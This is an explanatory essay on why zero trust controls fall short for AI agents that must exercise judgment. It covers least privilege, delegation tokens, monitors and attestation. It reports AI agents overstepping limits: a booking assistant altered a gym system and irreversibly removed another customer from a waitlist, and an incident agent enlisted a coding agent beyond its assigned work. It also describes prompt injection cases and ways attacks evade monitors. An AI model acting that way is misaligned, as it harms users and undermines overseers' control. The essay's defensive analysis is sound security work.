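# Limits of zero trust for AI agents that must exercise judgment

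## What is zero trust, and what does it assume about software?

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which no person, device or program gets access to anything just because it is inside an organization's network. Each request is checked separately and, if approved, gets only the access the task needs. Companies developed the approach for office networks and cloud services, and now apply it to AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps by operating other software. One difficulty is that people write security policies in advance, when they can't yet specify many of the decisions that make an agent valuable.

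Older networks relied on a perimeter. A firewall kept outsiders out, and anyone logged in on the inside could reach many systems. An attacker who got past the firewall, perhaps with one stolen password, could then move easily from machine to machine. Remote work, personal phones and rented cloud servers also left networks without a single perimeter to defend. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, publicized the case against relying on perimeters, and John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later coined the name "zero trust".

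*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reference text published as SP 800-207, compares this kind of checkpoint to airport security. Passengers clear security once and then mingle in the boarding area, where everyone is treated as trusted. Zero trust shrinks that area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource it protects.

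NIST's seven tenets can be summarized as three principles. The first is to verify every request. The system checks who is asking, what they may do and under what circumstances, and it keeps checking after login. Security people call this continuous verification, though NIST allows one check to cover a whole session until something changes. The second is least privilege. A person or program gets only the access that its task needs, so someone who only needs to read a file cannot delete it. The third is to assume breach. Defenders act as if an attacker already controls some machine or account on their own network, so they encrypt internal traffic, keep logs, and limit what a single stolen account can access.

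### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee in human resources (HR) opens the staff database from a company laptop. A program on the laptop intercepts the request and sends it to the *policy decision point*, the part of the system that rules on access. NIST divides this into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out. The engine checks the request against several records: the employee's identity and privileges, the state of the laptop (such as whether it has had its security updates), the database's requirements (such as a second login factor), and reports of current attacks.

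If the request passes, the administrator opens a channel between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database. The gateway and the program on the laptop together form the *policy enforcement point*. The database accepts traffic only through the gateway, and the administrator can close the channel when the session times out or an alarm goes off.

The engine can also take history into account. Rose and colleagues imagine an HR employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. A jump past 100 could set off an alert, as could an accountant trying to reach the financial system in the middle of the night from an unfamiliar place. These checks require a baseline of normal work, so NIST tells organizations to start with an inventory of users, equipment and business processes, and suggests a trial period in which the system mostly records requests instead of blocking them. An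 incomplete inventory usually causes the engine to refuse legitimate requests.

Rose and colleagues acknowledge that even a well-built system has a limit. An attacker who holds a real HR employee's credentials and laptop may still be able to open the staff database, and so may a dishonest employee. The engine controls access to the records, but as long as the pattern of requests looks ordinary, it has no basis for controlling what anyone then does with them.

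NIST meant all this to apply to software as well as people. It calls whatever makes a request a "subject", which can be a person or an application. In a few paragraphs, NIST also discusses AI tools that help run a network's defenses, and warns that an attacker might trick such a tool into doing something the attacker has no right to do. The rest of the document is about known users and known workflows.

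According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, traditional zero trust relies on predictability, because a conventional program makes the calls in its code and a logged-in user works through well-defined interfaces. This assumption fits programs better than people, who often act unexpectedly. A payroll service with permission to send payments will send the ones its code computes, so whoever grants access can, at least in principle, read the code to see how the service will use that permission.

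### What an agent does differently

The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that can make decisions and take action "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and other cyber agencies, explains that ordinary generative AI makes text or images for a person to use, whereas an agent connects to other software and can plan and act without a person stepping in. The guidance lists the risks of excessive privilege separately from the risks of an agent's behavior.

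The language model at the core of an agent produces only text. A surrounding program, the harness, gives the model instructions, background information and a list of tools, such as a command line or an email account. To act, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and specifies what to do with it, such as restarting the "checkout" service. If the permissions allow, the harness executes the call and returns the result to the model, which uses it to write the next request. This repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or something stops it.

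A zero trust policy can check each tool call between the written request and its execution, just as it checks the HR employee's request. But nobody knows the sequence of calls in advance, which is why Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions may be unpredictable when it is deployed.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares three ways of processing the same invoices. An employee notices odd details and decides whether to ask someone. A conventional program applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related letters, picks its tools, and adapts when information is missing. Suppose the agent discovers that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and pays to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. If the vendor is on the approved list and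 the amount is under the limit, every component lets the payment through. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI's remedy is to require a separate approval for new commitments, which is sensible and works because somebody anticipated the problem of contracts.

### An operations agent at 2 a.m.

An online shop might have an on-call operations agent. When an alarm goes off at 2 a.m., the agent reads the logs. It can restart services and change production settings, the live configuration that customers depend on.

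Some of an AI agent's decisions follow from a rule. For example, a checkout service might have failed three health checks in a row, and the company's written procedure calls for one restart and then, if that fails, a phone call to a human engineer. A policy engine can enforce the one-restart limit without understanding what went wrong.

On another night the checkout service is slow but running. The logs show that it has used up its connections to the database, and that someone changed a timeout setting that afternoon. The agent could raise the connection limit, which might clear the queue or overload a database that the warehouse also uses. It could reverse the afternoon's change without knowing why a colleague made it. It could restart the service, which would cut off customers mid-payment, or wake the engineer, which might cost half an hour of sales. The agent has permission for all four.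 Picking one takes *judgment*, which means choosing among permitted actions when no rule written in advance identifies the right one.

Suppose the agent raises the limit and this turns out to be the wrong choice. Its credentials are genuine, its software is up to date, and the policy lets it change that setting. It makes the change at 2 a.m., which would look odd for an accountant but is normal for an on-call agent. The policy engine correctly applies its rules and approves the change, and the database goes down. Zero trust can verify who is asking and what the policy allows, but an allowed action may still be the wrong one. How much of that risk can further checks and tighter permissions remove?

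Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends zero trust for agents but acknowledges this difficulty. Its announcement of *Zero Trust for AI agents*, a guide published on May 27, 2026, describes zero trust as a proven foundation that needs adapting, with cryptographic identities for agents, permissions scoped to each task, and protection against tampering with an agent's memory. It also says that traditional access controls "won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions". Anthropic sells both agents and security products, so it has a commercial reason to recommend zero trust, but marketing less easily explains why it would acknowledge this limit.

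### Chance and damage

The shop's agent might have misjudged the database, or an attacker could have caused the change. In *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. ASD's example is a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Logs can also contain planted text, since they often record what outsiders type into a website.

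Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) study agents on shared supercomputers in *Attestation is All You Need*. They point out that a hijacked agent doesn't need to break in, because it already holds valid credentials and its user's full permissions. They therefore call checks on who is asking, and in what context, "necessary but insufficient".

AI agents can also cause harm without an attacker. ASD (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permitted, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. It completed the task, but in a way the user had never approved. This was a failure of *alignment*, the degree to which a model's own choices match what its principals (the people it works for) want, including when nothing forces them to.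 Anthropic expects both misread intentions and prompt injection to become more serious as businesses trust agents with more consequential work.

Risk can be split into the chance that something goes wrong and the damage if it does. The most harm an agent could do with the access it has is usually called its *blast radius*. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), a guide by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, estimates blast radius as scope times severity. Scope can range from one file to the whole organization, and severity from an annoyance to a real incident. OpenAI counts the harm still possible with controls in place, and warns that requiring a person to approve each email before an agent sends it does nothing about a confidential file the agent has already read.

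*Containment* mainly reduces the damage an agent can do, while alignment mainly reduces the chance that it will act harmfully. Containment limits what the agent can do through controls outside the model, such as permissions, network rules and sandboxes (isolated environments for running programs). An instruction never to touch the database does not count as containment, because the model might disregard it.

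An example with invented figures shows why the difference matters. Suppose the shop's agent makes a bad settings change one night in 500, and each one costs $100,000. The average loss is $200 a night. If a new rule confines every change to a tenth of the servers, and the cost falls in proportion, the average drops to $20. A better model that errs one night in 5,000 also brings it down to $20, but each bad change still costs $100,000, compared with $10,000 under the rule. However, the rule also holds back good repairs.

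The same split appears in NIST's questions about prompt injection, where Booth and colleagues ask separately how to prevent it and how to minimize its impact afterward. The two goals overlap somewhat. Taking the delete command away from an agent reduces the chance of a deletion as well as the damage, and an agent that notices its own mistake and stops will do less harm than one that carries on. ASD (2026) recommends strict privilege controls and continuous monitoring, and also advises organizations to keep agents to low-risk tasks. Under that advice, the shop's agent probably wouldn't change production settings at all.

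Anthropic runs a real agent of this type with much narrower powers. Clinton's team built it for security incidents, including those that wake people at night. It could read production logs, post messages in the workplace chat service Slack, and draft a document for the post-incident review. The worst outcome the team could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines ending up in a restricted channel.

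In November 2025 the team upgraded the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the root cause, noted that no human had arrived yet, and used Slack to ask a second agent, which had access to the code, to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live. Clinton counts this as evidence that controls work on unpredictable agents. The review did work, but the original estimate of the blast radius was too small. The team learned from the upgrade that permission to post in Slack let the agent ask for help from any agent that answered there.

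## Can least privilege be defined when the steps are unknown?

The standard statement of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit after someone misuses a privilege.

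"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) uses an airline as its opening example. A human reservation agent can make bookings, and can cancel them for passengers whose names he supplies. A boarding agent can also print the passenger list for his own flights. The reservation agent can't print the list, so a police request for one has to go through a manager. The airline can set these permissions before either employee starts work because it knows what the two jobs involve.

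Saltzer and Schroeder thought fixed permissions were fairly easy to design, but that changing permissions during the work added a lot of complexity, especially when a running program requests the change. Suppose a file's owner withdraws access while someone is using the file. Letting that person finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting them off may ruin their work. An AI agent finds out what it needs as it works, so it often has to request these difficult changes while running.

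NIST raised its question about least privilege for unpredictable agents in a February 2026 concept paper that invited comments from industry. Booth and colleagues also asked in the paper whether policies can change automatically when an agent gains new tools, and what to do when an agent combines data from several places. An employee may be allowed to see each of three reports, but not the conclusion an agent reaches by combining them.

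The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk listing (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has published a summary of the comments and still invites more through the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for superintelligence). According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on the comments, companies and identity vendors agree that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to whoever operates them. Many people now give an agent their own password instead.

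*NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026) reports that the password company 1Password told NIST that agent identity is a set of problems, including how to enroll and authenticate an agent. NIST separately requested information on agent security. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus in those filings that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

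Most of this concerns identifying an agent and granting it limited permissions. NIST advises companies to keep those permissions tight, in line with business value and risk tolerance. That is reasonable, but an administrator can't use it to work out which permissions a particular task will need.

### Blocked work and idle permissions

Perfect least privilege would give an agent exactly the permissions its task turns out to need. If any are missing, the agent can't finish the task. If there are extras, an attacker could exploit them or the agent could misuse them through a bad decision. An administrator can work out the necessary permissions in advance for a fixed procedure, but an agent's needs may become clear only when the work is done, and somebody has to choose its permissions before then.

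Suppose an agent's work draws on 20 permissions, and each task has a 5% chance of needing each one, independently of the others. The average task needs one permission (20 × 0.05), but a role that covers every possible task must include all 20, so on average 19 go unused. If the administrator withholds ten, a task succeeds only when it needs none of them. The probability of that is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so withholding half of the permissions blocks about 40% of tasks.

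| Permissions withheld | Tasks blocked | Idle permissions during an average task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 19 |
| 5 | 23% | 14.25 |
| 10 | 40% | 9.5 |
| 15 | 54% | 4.75 |
| 20 | 64% | 0 |

Real needs are rarely independent, which can change the result a lot. If each of the ten withheld permissions is needed by 5% of tasks, the administrator blocks only 5% of tasks when the same tasks need all ten, but 50% when no task needs more than one. Roles work well when needs cluster, as with a boarding agent, who uses much the same few permissions on every flight. They probably work worse for an AI agent that a company buys to handle whatever comes up.

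Counting permissions also treats them as equally dangerous. Permission to overwrite a database from a backup could do more harm than the other 19 combined, and the agent might need it once a year. An administrator would want to withhold that permission first, even though no other can replace it when it's needed.

A task may also have more than one N. In the slow checkout example, each of the shop agent's four options needs a different permission, and the smallest grant isn't necessarily the best. Permission to restart one service is a small grant, for instance, but a restart would interrupt payments. If the administrator withholds permission for the right repair, the agent may pick a worse one that it is still allowed to make.

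An agent may also look for a way around the limits on its access. NIST warns that agents can try several routes to a goal, and that even one with tight permissions may exploit a software flaw or find a forgotten credential. The agent could then reach more than its permissions allow.

### Roles and short-lived credentials

The simplest way to choose G is to assign a fixed role. *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Okta, which sells identity software, counts fixed roles among the controls built for predictable users. Even for people, fixed roles tend to be broad, partly because employees accumulate permissions over the years. The security company Illumio found that few firms define which actions their agents may take, so the information needed to set an agent's role is often missing.

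Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent has access as well as what it can do. Many agents now carry an API key, which lets anyone who has it use a service. These keys often last for months and give access to the whole service, and people leave them in configuration files and logs where others can find them. With a task-scoped token, the harness requests permission for one action from an authorization server. The server checks the agent's identity against its policy and issues a signed token that specifies the resource, the action and an expiry time. The service then refuses any call the token doesn't cover. AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 talk gives the example of a token that lets an agent read Bob's calendar for the next 60 minutes.

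Much of the technology for this already exists. An extension to OAuth, the usual standard for granting access between online services, lets a program request detailed permissions instead of broad ones. Another extension ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the token generally can't use it. In September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens.

Scoping tokens to each task can greatly reduce exposure. A standing role with 20 permissions exposes 480 permission-hours a day. If the agent does ten tasks a day and each needs one permission for an hour, perfectly scoped tokens expose only 10 permission-hours.

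But somebody has to work out that the task needs Bob's calendar. If Bob keeps his travel plans in another system, the agent will need a second token partway through. The server could issue it automatically whenever the agent gives a plausible reason, but then the agent can access everything the server would issue on request, one token at a time. A person could approve each token instead, but NIST warns of consent fatigue, where people who see too many prompts click "allow" out of habit. Expiry also brings back Saltzer and Schroeder's problem of withdrawing access from someone who is still working, since a 60-minute token could run out halfway through a repair.

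### Delegation and the overlap of rights

Suppose a salesperson asks a company's agent what a colleague earns. The agent can read payroll because it also works for the HR department. If the payroll system checks only the agent's rights, the salesperson gets the answer.

Delegation is meant to prevent this. The token records both the agent and the person it is acting for, and the payroll system allows only what both are permitted to do. The salesperson has no right to read payroll, so the request fails. When an agent passes work to a second agent, the rights should stay the same or shrink at each step. The Transaction Tokens specification is intended to carry the original authorization along the chain so that later services can enforce that limit.

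Two industry coalitions asked NIST for precise, limited and enforceable delegation that would let people authorize a specific task without exposing their main credentials (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). The standards are still in progress. Identifying agents was a recurring theme at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which held a session on agent delegation (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*).

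Shared agents make the overlap harder to enforce. If an agent posts its answer in a channel with five members, all five can read it, so the agent should use only data that all five may see. Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Authorization the Operating System for AI Security* traces four severe vulnerabilities in technology from Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce to agents that served several users with no way to restrict their output to data all of those users may see.

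Even when delegation works, it bases the agent's access on who is involved rather than on what the task needs. A senior engineer and a general-purpose agent both have broad access, so their overlap is large whether the engineer wants a database rebuilt or a typo fixed. There may also be no user at all, as when an alarm triggers the shop's agent at 2 a.m., so the company has to decide in advance whose authority the agent acts on.

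Clinton avoids the problem by giving each of Anthropic's agents one of two kinds of identity. Some have a single-purpose service account with no human identity. Others work under an employee's own credentials, and the employee at the keyboard is accountable for the result. Clinton is wary of anything in between, where an agent uses someone's delegated identity in systems that person isn't watching, because it becomes unclear who is accountable.

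NIST is more worried about agents that run under an employee's account, since they can impersonate the employee and use all of that person's access. Clinton requires logs to distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, which helps investigators afterward but doesn't reduce the agent's access.

### Limits on each tool

*Least agency* extends least privilege from what an agent can reach to what each of its tools may do, how often and where. Clinton describes it as granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task. An agent might get permission to write email drafts but not send them, instead of general access to email. The shop's agent might get permission to raise the connection limit by up to 20%, once a night, on the checkout database only.

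These limits require less foresight than a full list of steps. An administrator who can't say how the agent will repair the checkout service may still know that no repair should delete the customer records. Clinton advises a company that fears losing its production database to remove the delete action from the agent's tools, because an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. This seems to me the strongest answer to unpredictable steps, since it relies on knowing which outcomes are unacceptable, and people often know that.

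General-purpose tools weaken this protection. Clinton warns that an agent with an engineer's browser or command line could delete the same database another way. Numerical limits also rely on guesses about what the agent will need to do. If the checkout service needs 30% more connections one night, the 20% cap blocks the right repair. And a harmful action that nobody anticipated may stay within every limit, as the contract renewal did in OpenAI's invoice example.

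Saltzer and Schroeder recommended starting with no access and adding what someone can justify, so they would have objected to starting with a full set of tools and removing the dangerous ones. An administrator who forgets to grant a permission soon hears complaints about refused requests, while one who forgets a prohibition may not notice for a long time that the system allows something it shouldn't. But starting with no access requires a list of what the agent will need, which nobody has when the steps are unknown.

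### Policies written by a model

Another option is to have a language model predict what each task needs and write a policy to match. In 2025, two Google researchers described a prototype called Conseca that does this. A group led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released a similar system called Progent, which also accepts policies written by people.

For the shop's agent, a policy-writing model might receive the alarm, a list of the shop's services and a description of the agent's tools. It would then write a short set of rules for this one task: the agent may read the checkout logs, restart the checkout service once, and set the connection limit between 100 and 150. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, would check every tool call and block any that the rules don't allow. If an attacker had planted an instruction in the logs to copy the customer database,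 the agent might try to follow it, but the program would block the call.

Suppose that, when choosing from the 20 permissions, the policy writer includes a needed permission 95% of the time and an unneeded one 5% of the time. The agent then holds about one idle permission on an average task, instead of 19. Each permission has a 0.25% chance of being both needed and missing (0.05 × 0.05), so across all 20 the policy blocks about 5% of tasks. No fixed role in the table comes close to matching both figures. But if the writer includes only 70% of the needed permissions, the policy blocks 26% of tasks.

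Those percentages measure the policy writer's judgment. The policy writer still has to foresee what a vague request will involve, though it is now a model instead of an administrator. The model is likely to do well on common faults and badly on strange ones, which are the cases where the shop most needs an agent that can improvise.

A second difficulty is deciding what the policy writer should be allowed to read. Conseca's policy model receives only trusted context, so an attacker can't influence the rules by planting text in a document that the agent reads later, but the model also can't use information in that document. On the night of the slow checkout, the clue about the changed timeout is in the logs, which may contain text from outsiders. Progent can update its policy during a task, so it can respond to such discoveries, but then whatever the agent has read may affect the new rules.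 Other designs isolate untrusted content from the model that plans the work.

Progent's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated office, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in what the agents read. Because each task has a known solution, AgentDojo is a better test of whether a policy stops attackers than of whether it allows work nobody expected.

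A person could check the policy before the agent starts. NIST mentions a related idea for reducing consent fatigue, in which the user approves a "flight plan" for the agent's actions. Reading one page of rules is easier than approving 40 separate calls. But the reviewer, too, has to decide before anyone has looked at the logs.

### The agent that asked for help

Anthropic's incident-response agent, which asked a coding agent for a fix after the November 2025 model upgrade, couldn't edit or delete anything, change permissions, or contact outside systems. Clinton's team later read in the agent's logged reasoning that it had noted its assigned work was done and had then considered fixing the problem itself.

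Saltzer and Schroeder described how to analyze a case like this. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever open a certain file, they wrote, one must check whether O'Hara has access, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may make that change, and so on. Anthropic's agent couldn't change code itself but could message an agent that could, so the analysis for AI agents must also include every other agent that might act on a request.

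On one reading, the grant allowed more in practice than before, although its wording was the same. The route through Slack had presumably existed under the older model, which never used it, so anyone who estimated the risk by watching that model would have missed the route. Clinton similarly advises setting limits on access and actions without relying on what the current model seems unable to do.

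The other reading, also Clinton's, is that the limits held, because the coding agent could only propose a change for a person to review. People could also follow the conversation in a Slack channel. Clinton estimated that the worst result of the new behavior would have been a proposed code change containing a line from the production logs.

Both readings are fair, but the protection came from a restriction on the coding agent. If that agent had been able to put code into production by itself, the first agent might have changed production through it without any new permissions. A company therefore can't judge whether an agent has least privilege by looking only at that agent's permissions. This is a single case that ended harmlessly, reported by a company that sells agents, so it doesn't show how often such limits hold.

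The agent's behavior was also useful. The task turned out to need a request for code, which nobody had foreseen, and the agent's permissions happened to allow one. A stricter administrator might have barred the agent from messaging other agents, which would have been closer to least privilege as Anthropic understood the job at the time but would have prevented the fix. Anthropic now regularly uses this kind of exchange between agents when it responds to incidents.

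## What can a check on each action verify?

An agent with narrow permissions has fewer options but still has to choose among them. A zero trust system also checks each tool call before it runs, and this check might catch a bad choice if the system had the right information.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists what a policy engine should take into account: the chain of people and agents whose authority the call uses, the operation, the target, the arguments, the limits of the delegated authority, the time and session, and a record of where the content behind the request came from. The paper reviews 89 sources and identifies limits on the combined effect of many separate calls as one of the main gaps.

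Suppose the online shop's engine receives everything on that list. At 2 a.m. on Monday, the checkout service freezes and the operations agent asks to restart it. A restart would take ten seconds and let customers pay again. At 2 a.m. on Thursday, the service freezes because it has lost its connection to its database, and it is holding 300 paid orders in memory until it can save them. The agent again asks for a restart, which would erase those orders. Both requests come from the same agent with the same authority, follow the same alarm, and name the same command and service. An engine with fixed rules will therefore treat them the same way, either allowing both and losing Thursday's orders or refusing both and leaving Monday's customers unable to pay.

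The shop could send the engine the number of unsaved orders and forbid restarts unless that number is zero. This is a good rule, but nobody can add a similar field for whether an action serves the shop's purpose. Someone has to work that out from the logs, the state of the database and what the shop cares about, which is the work the shop bought the agent to do.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

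Even a policy engine that observes every step perfectly cannot enforce some rules. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it just before a violation. Firewalls and policy engines that check tool calls both work this way.

The monitor has only a record of the steps so far, and it must judge each run without comparing it to other possible runs. It can't allow a violation on the chance that a later step will make up for it, because the run might end first. It also has to act after a finite number of steps. Schneider showed that a monitor with these limits can enforce only *safety properties*. A safety property is a rule that some bad event never happens, where the event would occur at a definite point in the run.

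Let Γ be the set of acceptable runs. If a run σ is outside Γ, then by some step i it has broken the rule in a way that no later step can repair. In symbols, σ[..i]τ is outside Γ for every continuation τ.

| Rule for the shop's agent | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete a storage volume (a virtual disk) | Yes | The delete command is the violation |
| Restart checkout at most once a night | Yes | The second restart is the violation |
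| Send nothing outside after reading customer records | Yes | The first message after the reading is the violation |
| Get checkout working eventually | No | A repair could always come later |
| Get checkout working within 30 minutes | No | The violation has a definite time, but a monitor can't stop the clock |
| Let outsiders infer nothing about customer records | Not exactly | It depends on what the agent would have done if the records were different |
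| Act sensibly | No | See below |

If "act sensibly" means that things must turn out well, there may be no definite moment when an agent violates it. A restart at 2:05 might look reckless until 2:20, when it turns out to have saved the database, but the monitor has to decide at 2:05. "Act sensibly" could also mean never taking a step that a sensible engineer would refuse. That rule has the right form, because a violation happens at a definite step, but the monitor would need a test for what a sensible engineer would refuse, and nobody knows how to write one that covers situations they haven't imagined.

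Ray (2026) applies Schneider's result to agents in *What Can Be Enforced?* and makes a similar distinction. Ray imagines an assistant that handles email and payments. A program can enforce a daily cap on transfers by keeping a running total, and it can block every message after the user withdraws access. A ban on emailing personal information to unapproved people is harder to enforce, because something has to decide whether a message contains personal information. Ray assigns that decision to a judge that sometimes makes mistakes.

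Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a stricter rule than the one people want. The strictest such rule blocks every action. A less extreme one would ban all restarts at night, which would save the shop's Thursday orders but leave Monday's customers waiting.

Schneider also warns that a rule against sending messages has to cover every way a program can send one, including any buried deep in the system.

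Engineers are getting better at writing such rules. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the whole run, so it can enforce rules about the order of actions, which a check on one request can't express. *Tether* (2026) needed 24 rules and many lists of exceptions for a realistic policy. It uses a language model to write machine-checked proofs that the rules guarantee certain properties. These proofs help catch mistakes in the rules, but people still have to choose the right properties to prove.

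### The confused deputy

A check can also go wrong when it correctly confirms that a program has permission. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler (a program that translates code) and name a file for its debugging notes. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system folder so that it could record usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records.

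One customer told the compiler to write its notes to the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that folder, found that it could, and let it overwrite the bills, even though the customer had no right to touch the file. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to indicate to the system which one it was using.

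Adding more checks to the compiler didn't look promising. Customers had good reasons to write to other folders, and Hardy recalls that the rule for opening a file grew to at least 14 "and"s and "or"s. Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the notes file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file unless the customer already had one.

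Prompt injection creates the same problem. An agent gets its authority from its user, but the model receives both the user's instructions and text from strangers as words. If the agent follows a stranger's instruction, the resulting tool call still carries the user's valid credentials. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this as a case where the agent is authorized but the use is not intended.

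Delegation tokens don't help when an attacker's text gets the agent to misuse a file that its user really may read and send.

Capabilities help more, but programmers can't always attach the right one to each action in advance. Hardy's compiler had separate, fixed code for writing statistics and for writing notes, so its programmers could attach the right capability to each. In an agent, the model's output determines what is written and where, and an attacker may influence that output.

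*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents a capability system for agents that pass work to other agents. Each agent has a grant that specifies a purpose, the types of data the agent may carry, what it may do with them and where it may send them. A helper agent can receive only part of the first agent's grant. In a test with 26 attacks, 18 leaked data when nothing restricted the agents, and three did under DelegateGuard. All three were in a code-review task where the agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read.

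A monitor may check who is acting, for what purpose, with which type of data and where the data will go, but not the content or its size. Tran-Truong and colleagues proved that if such a monitor allows a harmless comment in a public place, it must also allow a comment containing a secret, because every field it checks is the same. A monitor that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks.

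### Two failures at Anthropic

A similar gap appeared in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for general office work. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the agent's sandbox allowed network traffic only to approved destinations, including Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to run. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could get the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The network check allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list.

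The check worked as designed, but approving a destination had also approved everything an agent could do there. Anthropic now treats each entry on a list of approved destinations as a grant of capabilities. It fixed the problem with a tighter check inside the sandbox, which lets a request through only if it carries that session's own token. Anthropic put the check there because its servers couldn't distinguish the requests this check blocks from ordinary ones.

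In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested a different weakness internally by tricking an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a task that looked routine but included sending login credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the task in 24 of 25 runs. Every run used the same prompt, so the result measures how reliably this trick worked, not how often Claude falls for tricks in general.

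A check on who gave the instruction would have passed, because a real employee had typed it. Anthropic adds that its defenses within the model rely on the user's intent, and nothing here looked unusual. The company thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. It recommends keeping credentials where the agent can't read them and blocking connections to unapproved addresses, whatever the reason for the request.

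In both cases the remedy was more containment, even though checks on individual requests had approved the harmful action or would have. Defenders of zero trust can fairly count this in their favor, because neither remedy required anyone to work out what the agent or the employee was thinking. But someone had to identify the exact function or file to restrict, and the Cowork case shows that a careful company can easily miss one. A strict list of allowed addresses also suits a programming agent better than one whose job is to contact new suppliers.

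### Attesting the software and its behavior

Other proposals give the check more evidence. *Attestation* is proof that a system is running the approved software. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a version that runs the code in an isolated part of the hardware, which signs a statement of the code and settings it used. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a simpler check that compares the agent's model, tools and standing instructions with approved versions. This check runs only when a request first enters the system, not again for agents that the request reaches later.

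Checking that an agent has the approved model, tools and instructions can catch an attacker who swaps a tool or alters the instructions. But on Thursday night, the shop's agent passes this check and still asks for the restart that would erase 300 orders.

Li and colleagues therefore propose attesting behavior as well. Their system, AEGIS, gives each agent on a shared supercomputer a profile of allowed files, network addresses, tools, data volumes and running time. The user can write the profile, choose a template, or have a language model infer it from the task. A monitor in the operating system records what the agent does and sends a signed report to a central verifier every second. The verifier compares the report with the profile and looks for suspicious links between agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads. Depending on the violation, AEGIS can slow the agent,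 cut off its file access, or suspend or end its job.

Li and colleagues staged four types of attack, and AEGIS detected each one three times out of three, typically in about half a second. In the median run, the agents had sent out at most about 500 bytes by then. In a separate test, a policy that checked only file paths detected none of the four, so AEGIS's richer profile made a difference. AEGIS also raised no alarms during 42 legitimate actions, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 7%, 42 independent actions would pass without an alarm about one time in 20.

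Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile. Each attack they tested did something that the profile or the verifier's other rules could flag, such as opening a forbidden file. An unwise restart isn't a violation if the profile permits it. AEGIS also responds after the first bad step, so it works better against slow leaks than against a single command that immediately destroys something.

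### What is normal for open-ended work?

Anomaly detection learns what an agent usually does and flags departures, so no one has to list the allowed actions. NIST suggests flagging, for example, an HR employee who suddenly opens 100 staff records. This method could work well for an agent that processes similar invoices every day.

An agent that handles whatever comes up has a much less stable baseline. *TrajAD* (2026) reports a lack of datasets that compare normal agent runs with abnormal ones, and notes that a step can look plausible by itself but make little sense in the context of the whole run. Attackers can also stay within an agent's usual pattern. When Li and colleagues compared AEGIS with other defenses, a system that analyzed each agent's behavior separately missed all four attacks.

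False alarms are another problem. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites an earlier detector that flagged two-thirds of harmless activity. Better detectors exist, but their test scores can mislead because attacks are presumably much rarer in real use than in the test data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that attacks or anomalies made up about half of the test data for one detector and 39% for another.

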